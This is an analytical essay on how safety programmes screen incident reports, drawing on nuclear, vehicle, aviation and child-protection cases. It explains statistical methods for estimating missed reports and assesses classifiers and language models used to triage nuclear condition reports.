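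Other problems came from the reorganisation. Nobody had been assigned to coordinate the work since 1999, and the agency's procedures still described the old arrangement. Information did not routinely reach the NRC's specialists, so a corrosion expert might never see a report about corrosion. Staff who noticed a problem that could affect several plants had no convenient way to pass it on.

Part of the problem in this case was that the NRC screened individual reports but had few people looking across multiple reports. Misjudgement also contributed, mostly at the plant, where people saw the rust and treated it as a maintenance nuisance. A better regulator might have caught the corrosion earlier, but the clogged filters were much easier to see from inside the plant.

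Ader and colleagues found that no single group was coordinating the screening or distributing information. The Clearinghouse described earlier now does this work. They did not recommend how many people the programme needed, because that would have meant weighing the programme against the NRC's other work. They also warned against too much duplication. They called for periodic checks on the programme's effectiveness, but the NRC's two-yearly reviews stopped after 2012.

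### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2014 General Motors (GM) began recalling cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of the "run" position during driving. This stopped the engine and could keep the airbags from inflating in a crash. The recall soon covered 2.6 million small cars, and GM's compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

In *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), the Transportation Department's inspector general examined what happened to drivers' complaints to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA received about 78,000 complaints in 2014. One employee screened them first, at about 330 a day, and passed on roughly 10%. Even if he did nothing else in an eight-hour day, he had less than 90 seconds for each.

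This bottleneck may have contributed to the missed defect, but the faulty switch also produced complaints about both stalling and airbags, which look like separate problems to someone reading one complaint at a time. Manufacturers' warning data had a similar weakness, because they filed it under about two dozen broad categories.

But NHTSA's more experienced staff had also seen the evidence. In 2007 GM gave the agency a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash involving a Chevrolet Cobalt, which identified the ignition switch as a possible reason the airbags had not inflated. NHTSA staff read the report and overlooked the connection. That same year, the head of the division that screened for defects proposed an investigation of airbag failures in the Cobalt and a related model, based on 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 reports from GM. A panel decided the data showed no clear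 trend, and NHTSA did not open an investigation.

The inspector general found that staff lacked the training to understand some of what they were screening. They did not realise that a switch in the wrong position could disable the airbags, so the trooper's report seemed to describe an unexplained airbag failure unrelated to the stalling complaints. A panel comparing this car's airbag complaints with those for other cars could easily find nothing unusual.

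Hindsight matters more here than at Three Mile Island. In 2007 the agency had tens of thousands of other complaints, and airbags are meant to stay shut in some crashes, depending on the angle and speed. The panel's decision was wrong, but it might have looked reasonable to most people with the same figures. Overlooking the trooper's explanation is harder to excuse, because the agency could have tested it by asking one question of an engineer who understood airbags.

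Asking the same staff to review more complaints could have made things worse. Suppose a team has 2,000 hours a year for investigations. It can spend 40 hours on each of 50 cases or five hours on each of 400. Five hours might be enough to read a file and compare complaint rates, but not to learn how the airbag system gets its power. Reviewing 400 cases would look better in an annual report, but the team might have missed this defect in all of them. More screeners would have helped NHTSA with the complaints that nobody had time to read properly, but the agency also needed people who knew more about cars to interpret the evidence its staff did read.

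### Close passes at Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet landing at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying along the Potomac River on a published route that crossed under the approach to one of the runways. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, the route could leave as little as 75 feet of vertical separation from a landing aircraft.

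Existing data already showed the danger. In *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic in the Vicinity of Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport* (2025), the NTSB counted 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of these cases, about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

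Reviewing more individual events in depth would have been an inefficient way to discover this. If investigators had reviewed a random 1% of the 15,214 close passes, they would have studied 152 cases, including on average fewer than one of the 85 closest. Many of the others probably broke no rule, because controllers can allow pilots to keep clear of each other by sight, so an investigator would often have found nothing wrong. The FAA needed to count close passes by location, compare this route with others, and give someone the authority to move it.

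Judgement failed too. In its final findings in January 2026, the NTSB blamed the FAA for placing the route so close to the approach, for not regularly reviewing its routes and the available data, and for not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision there. Those recommendations suggest that at least some people had drawn the right conclusion without waiting for the count, but, as with the 1977 memo, the warnings did not reach anyone who would act on them.

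### Do small events predict large ones?

Fifteen thousand close passes, 85 very close ones and one collision form a pattern like the triangle taught in many safety courses. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published the original version in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He claimed that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Bird's ratio of 600 harmless incidents to one serious injury is a later version.

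Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, points out that Heinrich's original records no longer exist, so nobody can check his figures. More practically, he argues that reducing minor accidents doesn't reduce serious ones in proportion, because many serious accidents have different causes. If he is right, an organisation that studies a representative sample of its minor events will spend most of its time on problems that would not have killed anyone.

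*Accident Versus Near Miss Causation* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2004) argues that large and small events could share causes even if there were no fixed ratio between them, and that critics confuse these two claims. In a sample of British railway incidents, only three of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between near misses, events with damage and events with injuries. This result is more favourable to near-miss reporting than Wright's earlier comparison of near misses and unsafe acts, and it has the advantage of including events where people were hurt. But the sample was modest, so it may have missed real differences, and the result might not apply outside railways.

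The four cases suggest that whether a small event warns of a serious accident depends heavily on the kind of event. The 1977 valve failure at Davis-Besse predicted Three Mile Island because the equipment, the misleading water-level reading and the operators' response were nearly the same. At higher power, or with a slower response, it could have become the same kind of accident. The close passes over the Potomac would have been collisions if the timing had been slightly different. By contrast, a cut finger in a nuclear plant's workshop could not lead to core damage, whatever the timing.

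An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in March 2005. The independent panel led by James Baker (2007) found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was controlling dangerous processes well. The injury figures were real, but they mostly counted slips, falls and similar accidents, which have little to do with whether a tower overfills with flammable liquid.

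## How to estimate what the screen has missed

In an invented example, a programme receives 10,000 reports in a year, reviews 500 in depth, and finds that 120 of those are important. If its managers calculate the screen's recall using only the important reports they know about, they get 120 out of 120, or 100%. A very bad screen would also give 100%, because the calculation leaves out any important reports the screen rejected.

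Medical statisticians use the term verification bias for the error that arises when only patients who test positive on a quick test are given the definitive one. Doctors then learn which positives were false alarms, but they don't count the ill patients the quick test missed. In a safety programme, the in-depth review is the definitive test, and only screened-in reports get it.

The bias also distorts what a screening committee learns from experience. Members often hear that a review wasted time, but almost never that they should have ordered one. Suppose they respond by selecting only 250 reports, of which 90 turn out to matter. The share of worthwhile reviews has risen from 24% to 36%, but the programme now misses 30 important reports that it used to catch.

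### Sampling the discards

The most direct remedy is a discard sample, a random sample of screened-out reports that staff review in depth as if the committee had selected them. The calculation needs two steps:

estimated missed = reports screened out × (important reports in the sample ÷ sample size)

estimated recall = important reports selected ÷ (important reports selected + estimated missed)

In the invented programme, the screen rejected 9,500 reports. Staff draw 300 of these at random and find that three mattered:

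estimated missed = 9,500 × 3/300 = 95

estimated recall = 120 ÷ (120 + 95) = 56%

The sample contained only three important reports, and another random sample could easily have contained one or six. A 95% confidence interval for the share of important reports among the discards runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. That means between 20 and 275 missed reports, and a recall between 30% and 86%. The managers still can't tell whether their screen is fairly good or poor, but they have strong evidence that it doesn't catch 95% of the important reports. They could not have learned this from the 500 selected reports.

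A bigger sample narrows the range slowly. If staff reviewed 1,000 discarded reports and found ten important ones, they would still estimate that the screen had missed 95, with an interval of roughly 46 to 174 and a recall between 41% and 72%. But the sample of 300 already adds 60% to the year's 500 reviews, and a sample of 1,000 would triple the workload.

Lawyers use the same method, which they call an elusion test, when one side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant emails and the other suspects that the search missed some. The law firm Sidley describes a US patent dispute over a portable neck fan, in which an order required the plaintiff to redo part of its search and review a random sample of the documents it had left out. Safety programmes rarely have an opponent who can demand such a check.

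Drawing one random sample from all 10,000 reports is an impractical way to estimate the screen's recall, the share of important reports it selected, because only about two reports in 100 matter. To estimate recall to within five percentage points, staff would need about 385 important reports, which would mean reviewing about 18,000 reports, more than the programme receives in a year. e-Discovery Team's *Introducing “ei-Recall”* (2015) also rejects this approach for legal searches, because it can require samples of tens of thousands of documents when relevant ones are rare.

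Estimating recall from a discard sample also assumes that all 120 reports mattered. If 20 of them didn't, recall is 100 out of 195, or 51%. ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that sampling only the discards can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling documents that reviewers have already judged relevant or irrelevant. A safety programme could do this by giving a second team some of the 500 reports already reviewed. These should be mixed in with the discards, without labels, because people who know a committee has rejected a report will expect to find nothing in it.

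### When the sample finds nothing

The screen may have missed important reports even if a random sample of its discards contains none. If a share *p* of the discards are important, the probability that a random sample of *n* includes none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if reviewers check *n* discards and find no important reports, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

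For 300 reviews the limit is 1%, or 95 of the 9,500 discards. So even if staff had found no missed reports, the screen could have missed 95, the same number they estimated after finding three. Recall could still be as low as 56% when a manager can truthfully say that the screen was right about all 300 rejected reports that staff checked.

The sample size should therefore depend on what the programme wants to show. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* bases it on the number of relevant documents already found, the number set aside, the minimum acceptable recall and the expected share of relevant documents among the discards. To show that recall is at least 75%, the invented programme must show that it missed no more than 40 reports, or 0.42% of its discards. By the rule of three, that takes a sample of about 710 discards with no relevant reports among them. If the sample contains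 one relevant report, the required size rises to about 1,130. A programme that expects to find one or two should plan for the larger sample from the start, because adding reviews until the result looks good would bias the estimate.

No practical sample can rule out a very rare kind of report. Suppose staff want to show that no more than one discarded report in 10,000 describes a defect that could destroy the plant. By the rule of three, they would need to review 30,000 discarded reports and find no such defect, which would take a century at 300 reviews a year. If this year's discards contain exactly one such report, a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, staff would have to review 95% of the discards, which would leave little point in screening.

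A few events can carry much of the total risk, as the NRC's precursors show, so a programme with a recall of 90% could still have missed the one report that mattered most. A sample of discarded reports probably wouldn't reveal it. Sampling is good at finding common weaknesses in the screen, such as routinely rejecting reports about maintenance tools. To catch a unique and dangerous report, a programme has to rely on broad screening criteria and on staff who can insist on a review.

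### What two reviewers both overlook

Two people who screen the same reports independently can use a method called capture-recapture to estimate what they have missed. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If half of the next catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish.

Suppose reviewer A finds 40 important reports in a pile of 1,000, reviewer B finds 30, and 20 reports are on both lists. B found half of A's 40, so B probably finds about half of all important reports, and B's 30 suggest a total of 60:

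estimated total = A's finds × B's finds ÷ shared finds = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together they found 50 different reports (40 + 30 − 20), which leaves about ten that neither found. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be as high as 70, which would mean 20 missed by both. This method takes less work than a discard sample, which requires hundreds of in-depth reviews that mostly find nothing. Here, staff have to review only the 50 selected reports in depth, to confirm that they mattered. They can't skip this confirmation, because false alarms on only one list make the estimate too high. If five of the reports that only B selected turn out not to matter, the estimated total drops from 60 to 50.

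The formula holds only if a report that A overlooks is no harder for B to spot than any other, which is seldom true of safety reports. Suppose the pile really contains 100 important reports, of which 60 describe something alarming and 40 look like routine maintenance, as the clogged air filters at Davis-Besse did. Neither reviewer ever selects one of the 40. Their lists, and therefore the estimate, would be the same as before, but they would have missed 50 reports, not ten. Reviewers with the same training who read the same short text will overlook many of the same reports, so the estimate will usually be too low.

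Using reviewers with different backgrounds, such as an electrical engineer and a human factors specialist, can reduce shared blind spots. But if each mostly finds reports in their own field, too few reports will be found by both, and the estimate of missed reports will be too high. Capture-recapture is therefore better for warning that reports have been missed than for measuring how many. A high estimate from two similar reviewers is good evidence of a problem, since their shared blind spots would make the true number even higher. A low estimate is only weak evidence that few reports were missed.

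The second reviewer must also screen every report without knowing which ones the first chose. INPO's second reviewers screened only the reports the first had rejected, so INPO couldn't tell how many of the first reviewer's choices they would also have chosen, and couldn't have estimated how many reports both had missed.

### Agreement and planted reports

The two lists also show how much a report's fate depends on who screens it. A and B made the same decision on 970 of the 1,000 reports, counting the 950 that both rejected. That sounds excellent, but two people who each rejected nearly everything at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

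kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A selects 4% of reports and B selects 3%, so they would agree on 93.2% by chance (0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97). Kappa is (0.970 − 0.932) ÷ (1 − 0.932), or about 0.56, well short of complete agreement. Of the 50 reports that at least one of them selected, they disagreed on 30.

A low kappa can reveal a problem without any reports being investigated. In each of the 30 disputed cases, either one of the two reviewers misjudged the report or the criteria are too vague to give a right answer. High agreement proves much less, because reviewers can make the same mistake. The checklist for reviewing screening decisions in the IAEA's 2008 guide mostly concerns consistency, such as whether committees apply thresholds and significance ratings the same way each time. It also covers whether the levels of investigation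 they choose are adequate. A plant can assess consistency from its files, but it would need something like a discard sample to know whether the levels were adequate.

Unlike discard reviews, planted test reports have a right answer that the tester knows in advance. For example, a manager adds 40 reports to the normal flow that clearly deserve an in-depth review, and the committee selects 30. Recall on these reports is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 87%. This range is much narrower than the one from 300 discard reviews, and the test takes far less work.

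A test with made-up reports measures recall only on those reports, which may be easier to catch than real ones. Someone who makes up a report about a dangerous valve knows why the valve is dangerous and will tend to include the detail that reveals it. A better source is the original text of old reports whose importance became clear only later, with names and dates changed. The first report of the demineralised water leak in the IAEA's guide would be a good test, since the shortage of torque wrenches came to light only later. Even with such reports, the test covers only hazards that someone has already recognised.

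Planted reports can also do harm. An operator might take equipment out of service because of an invented fault, so someone in the control room has to know about the test. Staff who learn about the test afterwards may feel tricked, which is a serious problem because the system depends on their trust. It would be safer to tell the committee that tests will occur, without saying when, and to withdraw each planted report as soon as the committee has decided on it.

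### Dividing the review hours

If a programme can do only a fixed number of reviews, each discarded report it samples means one fewer review of a top-ranked report. Top-ranked reports are the most likely to matter, so reviews of the discard sample will probably find less. But a programme that reviews only top-ranked reports can't find out whether the ranking puts the important ones at the top.

One solution is to divide the reviews among three groups. Suppose the invented programme ranks its 10,000 reports and divides its 500 reviews like this:

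| Group | Reports | Reviewed | Important reports found | Estimated important reports in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 300 | 300 | 90 | 90 |
| Borderline | 1,200 | 100 (at random) | 6 | 72 |
| All others | 8,500 | 100 (at random) | 0 | Up to about 255 |

The estimated number of important reports in each group is the group's size multiplied by the share of its reviewed reports that were important. Each important report found in the borderline sample counts as 12 in the estimate. The last group needs the rule of three because its sample contained no important reports. The three samples must be kept separate, because combining them would give 96 important reports in 500 reviews, or 19%, which is not close to the rate in any of the groups.

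With this division, the programme finds 96 important reports, down from 120 when it used all 500 reviews on the top-ranked reports. But the managers learn that the borderline group probably holds dozens of important reports (between about 27 and 151), even though a review there is only a fifth as productive as one at the top. They might widen the selection, or look for what the six borderline finds have in common and change the criteria.

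The 100 reviews at the bottom are the only ones that can show that the ranking is badly wrong, for example because it puts every report from contractors at the bottom. A busy manager will want to cut them first because they seem the most wasteful, but they become more valuable over time. After three years with no finds in 300 reviews, the limit falls from 3% of the group to 1%, or about 85 reports a year, provided the screen and the mix of reports have stayed much the same.

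No single split between random and top-ranked reviews suits every programme. A new or recently changed screen needs a larger random share, because nobody knows how well it performs. A programme that has just had a serious accident may reasonably spend nearly all its reviews on the top-ranked reports for a while, but it should still keep some random ones. A computer should choose the random sample, because screeners tend to pick reports they already had doubts about, and multiplying up from such a sample does not give a reliable estimate of what the screen missed.

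### Checks at the NRC and its laboratory

Idaho National Laboratory, a government laboratory that works for the NRC, does the first screen of licensee event reports (LERs) for the NRC's precursor programme. The programme checks this screen in two ways. According to the NRC, the programme's manager attends the Clearinghouse meetings, held up to three times a week, where staff go through all LERs, and makes sure that the laboratory selected any event the manager thinks meets the programme's criteria. The other check is the search for overlapping faults that connected the two Hatch reports.

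In 2019 the two checks recovered two LERs that the laboratory had wrongly rejected, one because someone misinterpreted the report and the other because of a documentation error. One of these LERs described the Browns Ferry shutdown, which was a precursor. Without the checks, the NRC would have reported one precursor that year instead of two. The published totals appear to count the recovered reports as selected, so the first screen probably passed 33 of the 35 potential precursors, or 94%. It passed only one of the two actual precursors, but two events are far too few to estimate recall, since one catch out of two is compatible with almost any value.

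The Clearinghouse check covers every LER, so it is closer to a complete second screening than to a sample. It could support a capture-recapture estimate if the NRC published how many events the manager had flagged and how many of those the laboratory had also selected. But the manager applies the same criteria as the laboratory, so the check can reveal mistakes in applying the criteria but not flaws in the criteria themselves. For example, a second person who followed the rules would also have rejected the Brunswick leak.

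A discard sample for this programme would need reviewers who could ignore the screening criteria and judge how close each event came to core damage. There were only 183 discards in 2019, so a quick review could have covered them all. At half an hour each, an experienced analyst could have read them in about 92 hours, or two to three weeks, and then calculated the risk of any event that looked worrying.

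Idaho National Laboratory already uses random selection in its other work for the NRC. Its engineers code equipment failures and other events so that analysts can estimate how often they happen. In *NRC Reactor Operating Experience Data*, St. Germain (2014) describes how a second qualified engineer checks every coded record, and how the software then draws a random sample for independent quality review twice a year. He doesn't give the error rate from these reviews.

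The sample comes from the coded records, so it can show whether the coding is accurate but not whether the engineers coded everything they should have. They code failures for only a selected set of equipment, while the industry database they draw on covers more than a million devices. If an important failure involves a device outside the set, no check of the coded records will find it. The laboratory has had the software and the routine for random re-checks since at least 2014, so it could presumably also draw a sample of rejected reports.

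### An audit that could not see the discards

NRC inspectors also screen the problems they notice during plant inspections, classifying each as minor or "more than minor". Only the second group become potential findings. The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded in its *Audit of the NRC’s Nuclear Power Reactor Inspection Issue Screening* (2021) that staff were screening issues in accordance with the agency's guidance.

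The auditors examined 142 violations from January 2017 to September 2020 that fell under the NRC's traditional enforcement programme, which covers matters such as wilful misconduct and obstruction of the regulator. Inspectors had recorded 50 of these (35%) incorrectly in the agency's database, and 12 did not meet the requirements for inspection reports. Thirteen should not have been in the database as traditional enforcement violations. The auditors also reviewed 114 inspection results from 2019 and 2020 and interviewed staff and managers.

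These tests all used documented results, and the NRC generally doesn't document issues that inspectors consider minor. If an inspector had wrongly dismissed a serious problem as minor, the auditors would usually have found no record of it. Their conclusion about screening is therefore strongest for the issues that inspectors documented. This is verification bias, and a larger sample of documented results would not have removed it.

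Inspectors should keep a brief record of each issue they dismiss and why. This would add paperwork, and the NRC understandably doesn't want to fill its files with trivia. But two sentences per issue would be enough for someone to draw a random sample later and check those issues at the plant.

### A discard sample in child protection

The clearest published example of a discard sample comes from child protection, a field outside the industries discussed so far. In Minnesota, 87 counties and two tribes screen reports that a child may have been abused or neglected. In 2018 they received 86,060 reports and screened out 48,593 (56%), more than nine in ten of these because the allegations did not meet the legal definition of maltreatment.

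Since September 2014, teams have reviewed a random sample of about 5% of screened-out reports each month, according to the Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Minnesota Annual Child Maltreatment Report, 2018* (2019). State law requires such reviews, and Minnesota Statutes' *260E.38 Audit* (2024) requires the human services commissioner to publish a summary of the results every year until 2032. County staff therefore know that an outsider may check any report they reject and that the overall results will be published.

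Five per cent of the 2018 discards is about 2,430 reports, enough for a fairly precise statewide estimate. If the teams judged 24 of them wrongly rejected (an invented number), that would suggest about 480 wrong rejections statewide, with an interval of roughly 310 to 710. Estimates for individual agencies would be much less precise. If the sample were divided equally, each of the 89 agencies would have about 27 reviews a year. By the rule of three, an agency with no errors in 27 reviews could still be wrongly rejecting up to 11% of the reports it screens out.

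The teams judge whether the screening decision was correct, not what happened to the child. A teacher's vague report about a bruise may correctly fall below the legal threshold even though someone is beating the child. The sample shows how often agencies misapply the threshold, but not how many maltreated children the threshold excludes. To measure that, agencies would have to investigate a random group of families whom they have no legal grounds to investigate. Nuclear plant operators don't have this problem because they can inspect their own pumps at any time.

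### Repeat events as evidence of misses

Few plants that follow the example indicators in the IAEA's 2008 guide are likely to sample the reports they discard. Four of the ten indicators count volumes, such as the number of events in each category or of reports sent to the regulator. Three are ratios, such as the share of events that screening assigns to a given level or priority, and two measure speed. A plant could do well on all of these nine while its committee rejected the wrong reports.

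The remaining indicator, the number of repeat events for which earlier operating experience was available, comes closest to measuring misses. If a pump fails in a way that someone described two years before, the plant had a warning and didn't use it well, but the screen may not be the cause. The earlier report may have had a full investigation and a corrective action that didn't work, or it may have come from another plant and never reached the right engineer. The Three Mile Island accident, for example, repeated an event that the NRC had already investigated.

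A plant can make the indicator more useful by tracing what happened to the earlier report each time. If the committee sent most of the earlier reports to trending, the screen needs attention, but if most led to investigations, the corrective actions need attention instead. The IAEA recommends that plants assess their own screening periodically, typically once a year, and consider exchanging staff with other stations to do so. Visiting staff would be well placed to trace the earlier reports because they didn't make the original decisions.

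Such tracing depends on screeners recording their reasons. At NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, auditors looked at complaints from late 2013 that the more experienced screeners had decided not to pursue. In 57% of these cases the screeners had given no reason, according to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General. Without a recorded reason, nobody can tell whether a screener misunderstood the complaint, lacked information or made a reasonable judgement that turned out badly.

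The same auditors traced early warnings about the General Motors ignition switch. In September 2003 a driver complained that the engine of a Saturn Ion had shut off three times when the driver's knee hit the keys. Contractors filed the complaint under "unknown or other" and headlight switches, so a later search by category for ignition problems would not have found it. Such a review can show exactly where a warning was lost, which a recall figure cannot. But it starts from a defect that has already killed people, and it does not show how many other defects the screen has missed.

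Minnesota uses a faster version of the same idea, tracking whether children named in a screened-out report appear in a screened-in one within 12 months. A second report doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong, since the family's situation may have changed, and a child whom nobody reports again looks like a success even if that decision was wrong. Agencies recorded the alleged victims' identities in 92% of the reports they screened out in 2018, so the state could not track the children in the other 8%.

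## Sorting reports by machine

Software can do part of the screening. The simplest kind searches for keywords, but a rule that flags every mention of an emergency cooling system will also flag a report that an operator was late for training on that system. A classifier, which engineers train on thousands of past reports that people have already categorized, does better. It assigns categories to new reports, usually with a confidence score. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do the same job from written instructions, without training on a plant's own reports.

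A model can do four jobs in a screen, and its mistakes matter more in some than in others. It can rank the reports so that the committee starts with the highest ranked. An important report ranked too low stays in the pile, but the committee may never reach it. The model can also act as a first reader, closing routine reports by itself and passing on the rest. This saves the most work but carries the most risk, because a person may never see a wrongly closed report. It can act as a second reader, checking reports that people have already screened and flagging any they may have missed. Its false alarms then take time to check, but its misses leave the plant no worse off than before. Finally, it can group similar reports, which helps people spot trends but doesn't decide what happens to any one report.

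### Rare reports and false alarms

Suppose a programme receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 (1%) are important. Its model has a sensitivity (also called recall) of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the important reports, and a specificity of 95%, meaning it leaves 95% of the unimportant reports unflagged.

important reports flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

unimportant reports flagged = 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

total flagged = 90 + 495 = 585

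The model misses ten important reports, and only 15% of the 585 it flags are important. Unimportant reports outnumber important ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces hundreds of false alarms. The model is still very useful, since a random sample of 585 reports would contain only about six important ones.

If staff can examine only 200 of the 585 flagged reports and choose them at random, they will find about 31 important ones, and recall will fall from 90% to 31%. The other 59 important reports will be flagged but not examined. Raising the model's sensitivity to 95% would hardly help, because staff would still find only about 32. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At 99% specificity, the model would flag only 189 reports, and staff could examine them all.

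If the model also scores the reports it flags, staff can start with the highest scores. They would find all 90 important reports in the first 200 if the ranking were perfect, but only 31, as before, if it were no better than random. A manager choosing a model for this programme should therefore ask how many important reports it puts in its top 200.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a model, as it is for a committee. This model classifies 95% of reports correctly, but a program that closed every report unread would be 99% accurate. A random sample of 300 of the 9,415 unflagged reports would include none of the ten misses nearly three-quarters of the time.

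### Learning the committee's mistakes

Engineers usually train a classifier on past screening decisions, because a plant has tens of thousands of those and very few fully investigated reports. The classifier therefore learns to predict which reports the committee would select, and these may not be the important ones.

In the earlier example, a committee selected 50 reports out of 1,000. Twenty of them were important, but the committee missed another 30 important reports. A model that copied the committee exactly would agree with it 100% of the time and have a recall of 40%. A perfect model would select all 50 important reports, but it would disagree with the committee on 60 reports and appear to miss 60% of those the committee had selected. A manager who judged the two models by how well they matched past decisions would therefore choose the one that copied the committee.

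More training data reduces the effect of random human errors but not consistent ones. If tired screeners occasionally misjudge a report, their mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples. But if a committee always wrongly sends reports about missing tools to trending, each additional year of its decisions reinforces that mistake in the model.

A second problem arises once the model closes reports by itself, because its decisions go into the plant's records. If engineers later retrain it on those decisions, its confidence rises without any new evidence. *Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022), prepared by the software company Nuclearn for the Electric Power Research Institute, advises plants to leave these records out of the training data. It recommends that in the long term plants send a random 5–10% of the reports the model could have handled to human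 screeners, without telling them which ones. This provides new training examples and shows whether the model's decisions still match the screeners'. It doesn't replace a discard sample, though, because screeners who read these reports as quickly as usual can repeat their old mistakes.

### Trials with nuclear condition reports

Nuclearn sells this kind of software, so it had an interest in the results, and its survey describes systems from before the current language models. It is still a rare account of what happened at real plants. It covers eight unnamed utilities, three of which did not respond. Three of the others had these results:

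| Utility | Reports | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | About 9,000 a year at one plant | Agreed with people on priority for 96.9% of reports, on severity for 83.1%, and on both for 80.0% | Recommendations to the committee |
| E | No published number | About 79% accuracy on priority | Pilot only, not accurate enough to automate |
| G | About 20,000 a year | Utility reported 100% accuracy on severity for the reports it automated | Screens about 20% of reports with no human screener |

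According to EPRI, reports usually divide among three severity levels at about 80%, 19% and 1%. At a plant with that split, a program that gave every report the lowest level would score about 80%, nearly as high as Utility D's 83.1% agreement rate for severity. Utility D's rate also leaves about 1,500 disagreements a year, and it doesn't show how many of those were serious reports that the model rated too low.

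Before the software, screening cost $112 per report, with five or six people meeting four times a week and 20 to 30 others contributing. EPRI puts the new cost at about $13. That is close to the software's annual fee divided by the number of reports, so it probably leaves out the time people still spend checking the recommendations.

Utility G was more cautious. It used its model only to advise staff for almost two years before letting it screen any reports alone, starting with those for which the model's confidence was highest. Even these reports still went to a management review. The claim of 100% accuracy is hard to assess, though, because EPRI found no specific quality control method at any of the utilities. Most relied on people to review nearly everything the model produced. Once a plant stops doing that, it may record no errors only because nobody has noticed them.

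EPRI suggests comparing a model with human screeners rather than with perfection, and estimates from anecdotal experience that humans are 95–99% accurate on most decisions. The comparison is fair if both make the same kinds of mistakes, but a model can be right as often as a person and still misjudge every report of one unusual kind. EPRI also recommends that people continue to handle the most critical reports, which is sensible but requires identifying those reports first. At Utility A, fewer than 1% of some 410,000 reports were significant, so a model has few examples of significant reports to train on.

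The guide also shows how a plant might decide when to let the model act alone. If automating a report correctly saves $100 and a wrong decision costs $2,400, the plant breaks even when the model is 96% confident:

2,400 ÷ (2,400 + 100) = 96%

EPRI advises starting with a higher threshold, partly because models' confidence scores are often wrong. The average cost of a mistake is also very uncertain. Suppose one wrong decision in 10,000 leads to a $50 million loss. That adds $5,000 to the average cost of a mistake and raises the threshold to 98.7%. A plant that has never had such a loss will probably leave it out of its estimate.

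### A language model at Ontario Power Generation

Language models need no training on past decisions, but people still write their instructions and judge their answers. de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on records from Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility. Of 100,000 records, people had classified 9,642 as related to safety, which here meant workers' health and safety. The team kept rewriting the instructions:

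| Instructions | Recall | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| General description of a safety event | 99.2% | 29.3% |
| Three specific criteria | 46.1% | 51.1% |
| The criteria, plus warnings about corrective actions and very unlikely harm | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Final version, with a score from 0 to 100 and a threshold of 70 | 78% | 77.1% |

With the first instructions, the model caught nearly every safety record but also flagged about 70,600 of the 90,358 other records. The team attributed this to the company's strong safety culture, in which staff mention safety in almost every record because that is how work gets priority.

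The second version, which De Costa and colleagues describe as a significant improvement, had higher accuracy, but its recall fell by more than half. If the 10,000 records in that trial had the same mix as the full set, the model flagged 46% of the safety records and 48% of the others, which is slightly worse than choosing at random.

The paper calls the final results the best so far, although the third version did better on both measures. The advantage of the final version is that the utility can adjust the threshold to how many records its staff can check. At a threshold of 70, this version would miss about 2,100 of the 9,642 safety records and wrongly flag about 20,800 others. Newer models would probably do better, but a utility would still have to balance missed reports against false alarms.

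The test may also have been easier than real screening. Its records came from a database that staff had built by searching the main system for possible safety events and reviewing the results. The test therefore left out any safety event the searches missed, and the recall figures don't account for those events. The team proposes using the model as an additional layer, with people making the final check, which suits its performance better than letting it close records on its own.

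### Laboratories and the regulator

Idaho National Laboratory has developed its own classifier for condition reports, which *MIRACLE*, by Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues, offers for licence. The classifier gives each report a confidence score for whether it describes a condition adverse to quality. *MIRACLE* states that the classifier performs 5% better than competing products, but gives no study or measure to support this.

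Researchers at the laboratory and the University of Idaho have also tried dividing the work between two models. *A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework for U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find shutdown initiating events, which can start an accident sequence while a reactor is shut down. One model first removes irrelevant reports, and a small language model then sorts the rest into four types. On a set of 10,928 events, the first stage removed more than 97% of the irrelevant ones, and the second averaged 95.1% accuracy. The first percentage is a specificity, so it doesn't measure how many real initiating events the first stage also removed. That number matters more for safety, because those events never reach the second model.

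Like the utilities, the researchers had few labelled examples, some types that were much rarer than others, and errors in the labels. The NRC is now working with France's ASNR and Germany's GRS, two nuclear safety organisations, on a framework for using language processing in regulation. The NRC's part covers classifying and analysing event reports.

### Grouping similar reports

A grouping tool could help with new kinds of failure that fixed codes leave out, because it needs no list of categories in advance. Idaho's software can look for words that often occur together across many reports and treat each set as a topic. According to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, it can also rank reports by importance. EPRI describes a pilot in which the models worked across several sites. A fault that happens once at each of ten plants looks like a pattern only when someone combines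 the plants' reports.

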